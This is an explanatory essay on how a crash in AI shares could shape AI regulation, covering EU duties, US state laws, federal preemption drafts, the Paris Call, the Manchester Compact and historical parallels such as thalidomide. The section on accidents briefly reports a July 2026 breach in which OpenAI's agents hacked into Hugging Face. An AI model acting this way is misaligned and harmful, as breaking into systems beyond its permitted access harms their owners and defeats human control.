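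A crash would more likely stall the high-risk duties than speed them up. Companies would ask for another delay, and a government facing rising unemployment would find it hard to refuse. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce large-scale risks. These have applied since August 2025 and would probably survive, but how strongly they were enforced would depend on the budget of the EU's AI Office.

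Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* (2026) found in October that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law, so states had written their own. California's law on advanced models, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. New York passed a similar law. Colorado's broader law has ended up in court.

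These laws would stay in force after a crash, but states could have less money to enforce them. California depends heavily on income tax from rich residents whose earnings rise and fall with share prices, and its income tax revenue fell by about a quarter in one year after the dot-com crash. New state laws would probably shift towards electricity bills, because a crash would immediately create a dispute over who pays for new power plants and lines. Utility companies plan to spend $1.4 trillion on these between 2025 and 2030, much of it for data centres. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School told the Bulletin that if the data centres close early, some utilities would ask regulators to let them recover the cost from everyone. By late 2025, nearly 30 states had proposed or approved special electricity rates for very large customers, and some of these rates include fees for leaving early.

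**Federal attempts to override the states.** In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot itself repeal them. The most serious attempt in Congress came on 4 June 2026, when Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

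The draft Great American AI Act would require OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to undergo audits twice a year in exchange for a single national rulebook, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups also opposed it. The draft would override state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The Californian and New York laws on advanced models cover AI development.

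This bargain suggests that weaker companies may not mean stronger safety rules. The companies want to escape fifty sets of state laws, which gives Congress something to trade for audits. If a crash left the companies too weak or distracted to push for a national law, the audits might disappear along with the override of state laws. A crash could also revive the override without the audits, as a measure to help a struggling industry. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development* that Congress had dozens of other bills to regulate or promote AI by September, so members would have many alternatives.

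The midterm elections made the outcome harder to predict. Tangermann writes that lawmakers who ran against data centres will take control of Congress in early 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Athena Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could set a federal standard and toughen oversight.

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety and security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to alert one another about serious incidents, but set no deadlines. A crash would not change the text, but a company that wanted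 to save money could decide that testing was no longer appropriate.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the **Manchester Compact** on 30 November in a speech that the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants countries to agree on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. He plans to pursue the agreement when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that a British AI bill would probably have to wait for the international principles.

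Of the main proposals, this one has the most to lose from a bust. Burnham's case rests on the claim that AI may soon improve itself without human direction, and a bust would make that sound less likely, whatever the research showed. The G20's leaders began meeting in November 2008 because of the financial crisis. If AI debt caused another crisis, they would focus on banks in 2027, and the compact might be reduced to a paragraph in a statement on other matters. A delay in Manchester would then delay the British bill too.

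| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Likely effect of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties | Law, postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Stall |
| EU duties on the most powerful models | In force | Little change to the law, less money to enforce it |
| Californian law on advanced models | In force | The same |
| New state laws | Proposals | Redirect towards electricity bills and jobs |
| Federal override with audits | Draft | Stall, or return without the audits |
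| Paris Call | Voluntary promise | Survive on paper |
| Manchester Compact | Proposal | Stall, or redirect towards financial stability |

### Anger against fear

One reason to expect a wave of rules after a crash is that the public would blame the industry. People were already hostile to data centres before share prices fell, which was not true of internet companies in 2000. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota who studies financial manias, told the Bulletin that another bailout could lead to deeper polarisation and "perhaps true populist movements". Banner's point about gains also applies, because tens of millions of people now profit from AI shares through their pensions and savings, and a crash would remove that reason to leave the industry alone.

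Weaker lobbying should also help, but probably not for long. The crypto industry was in disgrace at the end of 2022 and among the biggest spenders in American politics by 2024. The largest AI investors, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, would still have profits from other businesses to pay for lobbyists during the slump. A crash would also leave fewer firms, and they would be easier to organise, since in Olson's account a small group wins mainly because each member has a lot to gain.

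Fear for jobs and growth pushes against regulation, and the JOBS Act suggests that this fear outlasts the anger. AI construction is a large part of American investment, so a crash would put builders and electricians out of work as well as engineers. A politician who had opposed a data centre in 2026 might want one in 2028 for the jobs. Opponents of limits on training large models would argue that the industry was already badly weakened.

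Leicht expects the charge that the danger was hype all along to hit policy advocates hardest. It would do little harm to rules on hiring software, fake images or electricity rates, but great harm to compulsory audits and limits on training. So blame would help pass laws about money, while lost credibility would hold back laws about dangerous systems.

The November sell-off was too short to test any of this. Burnham gave his speech ten days after the worst week, so a steep fall in AI shares did not immediately silence a government. But by then prices were already recovering, and the newest models were still impressive.

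### Accidents do not wait for the market

Sarbanes–Oxley followed a fraud more closely than it followed a crash, and a dangerous event can lead to a law without any fall in prices. The clearest example is in drug regulation. Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying to tighten American drug laws since the end of 1959, with little success. In July 1962 the Washington Post reported that Frances Kelsey, a government reviewer, had kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market. The drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Congress passed a drug law within three months. It required companies to prove that a new drug worked before they could sell it, which had been proposed before the scandal and had little to do with birth defects.

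A stock market crash could not build support for AI safety rules the way thalidomide built support for drug regulation. The public saw thalidomide's victims and everyone could understand the danger, and the required remedy, checks before sale, was close to what reformers already wanted. American lawmakers acted even though most of the harm was abroad.

AI has not had an event of that kind. The closest was the breach of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, but by late October Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law. Three months is less than the gap between Enron's bankruptcy and Sarbanes–Oxley, so the breach may still lead to legislation. But nobody was injured, and a hacked website is a familiar kind of story. Incidents also draw attention to the specific harm they involve. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over his personal conduct,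 Tangermann expected the scandal to bring scrutiny of chip exports.

An accident during a bust would be unusually likely to lead to regulation. People would see that the technology was dangerous even though its investors had lost money, so it would be harder to dismiss the risks as hype. Companies would also have less money to fight new rules.

Lawmakers can react only to accidents they hear about. Under a voluntary declaration such as the Paris Call, a struggling company could probably hide a near miss. California's law requires the largest developers to report serious incidents to the state. A market crash would make that requirement more useful, if California still had staff to read the reports and inspectors to check what companies had left out.
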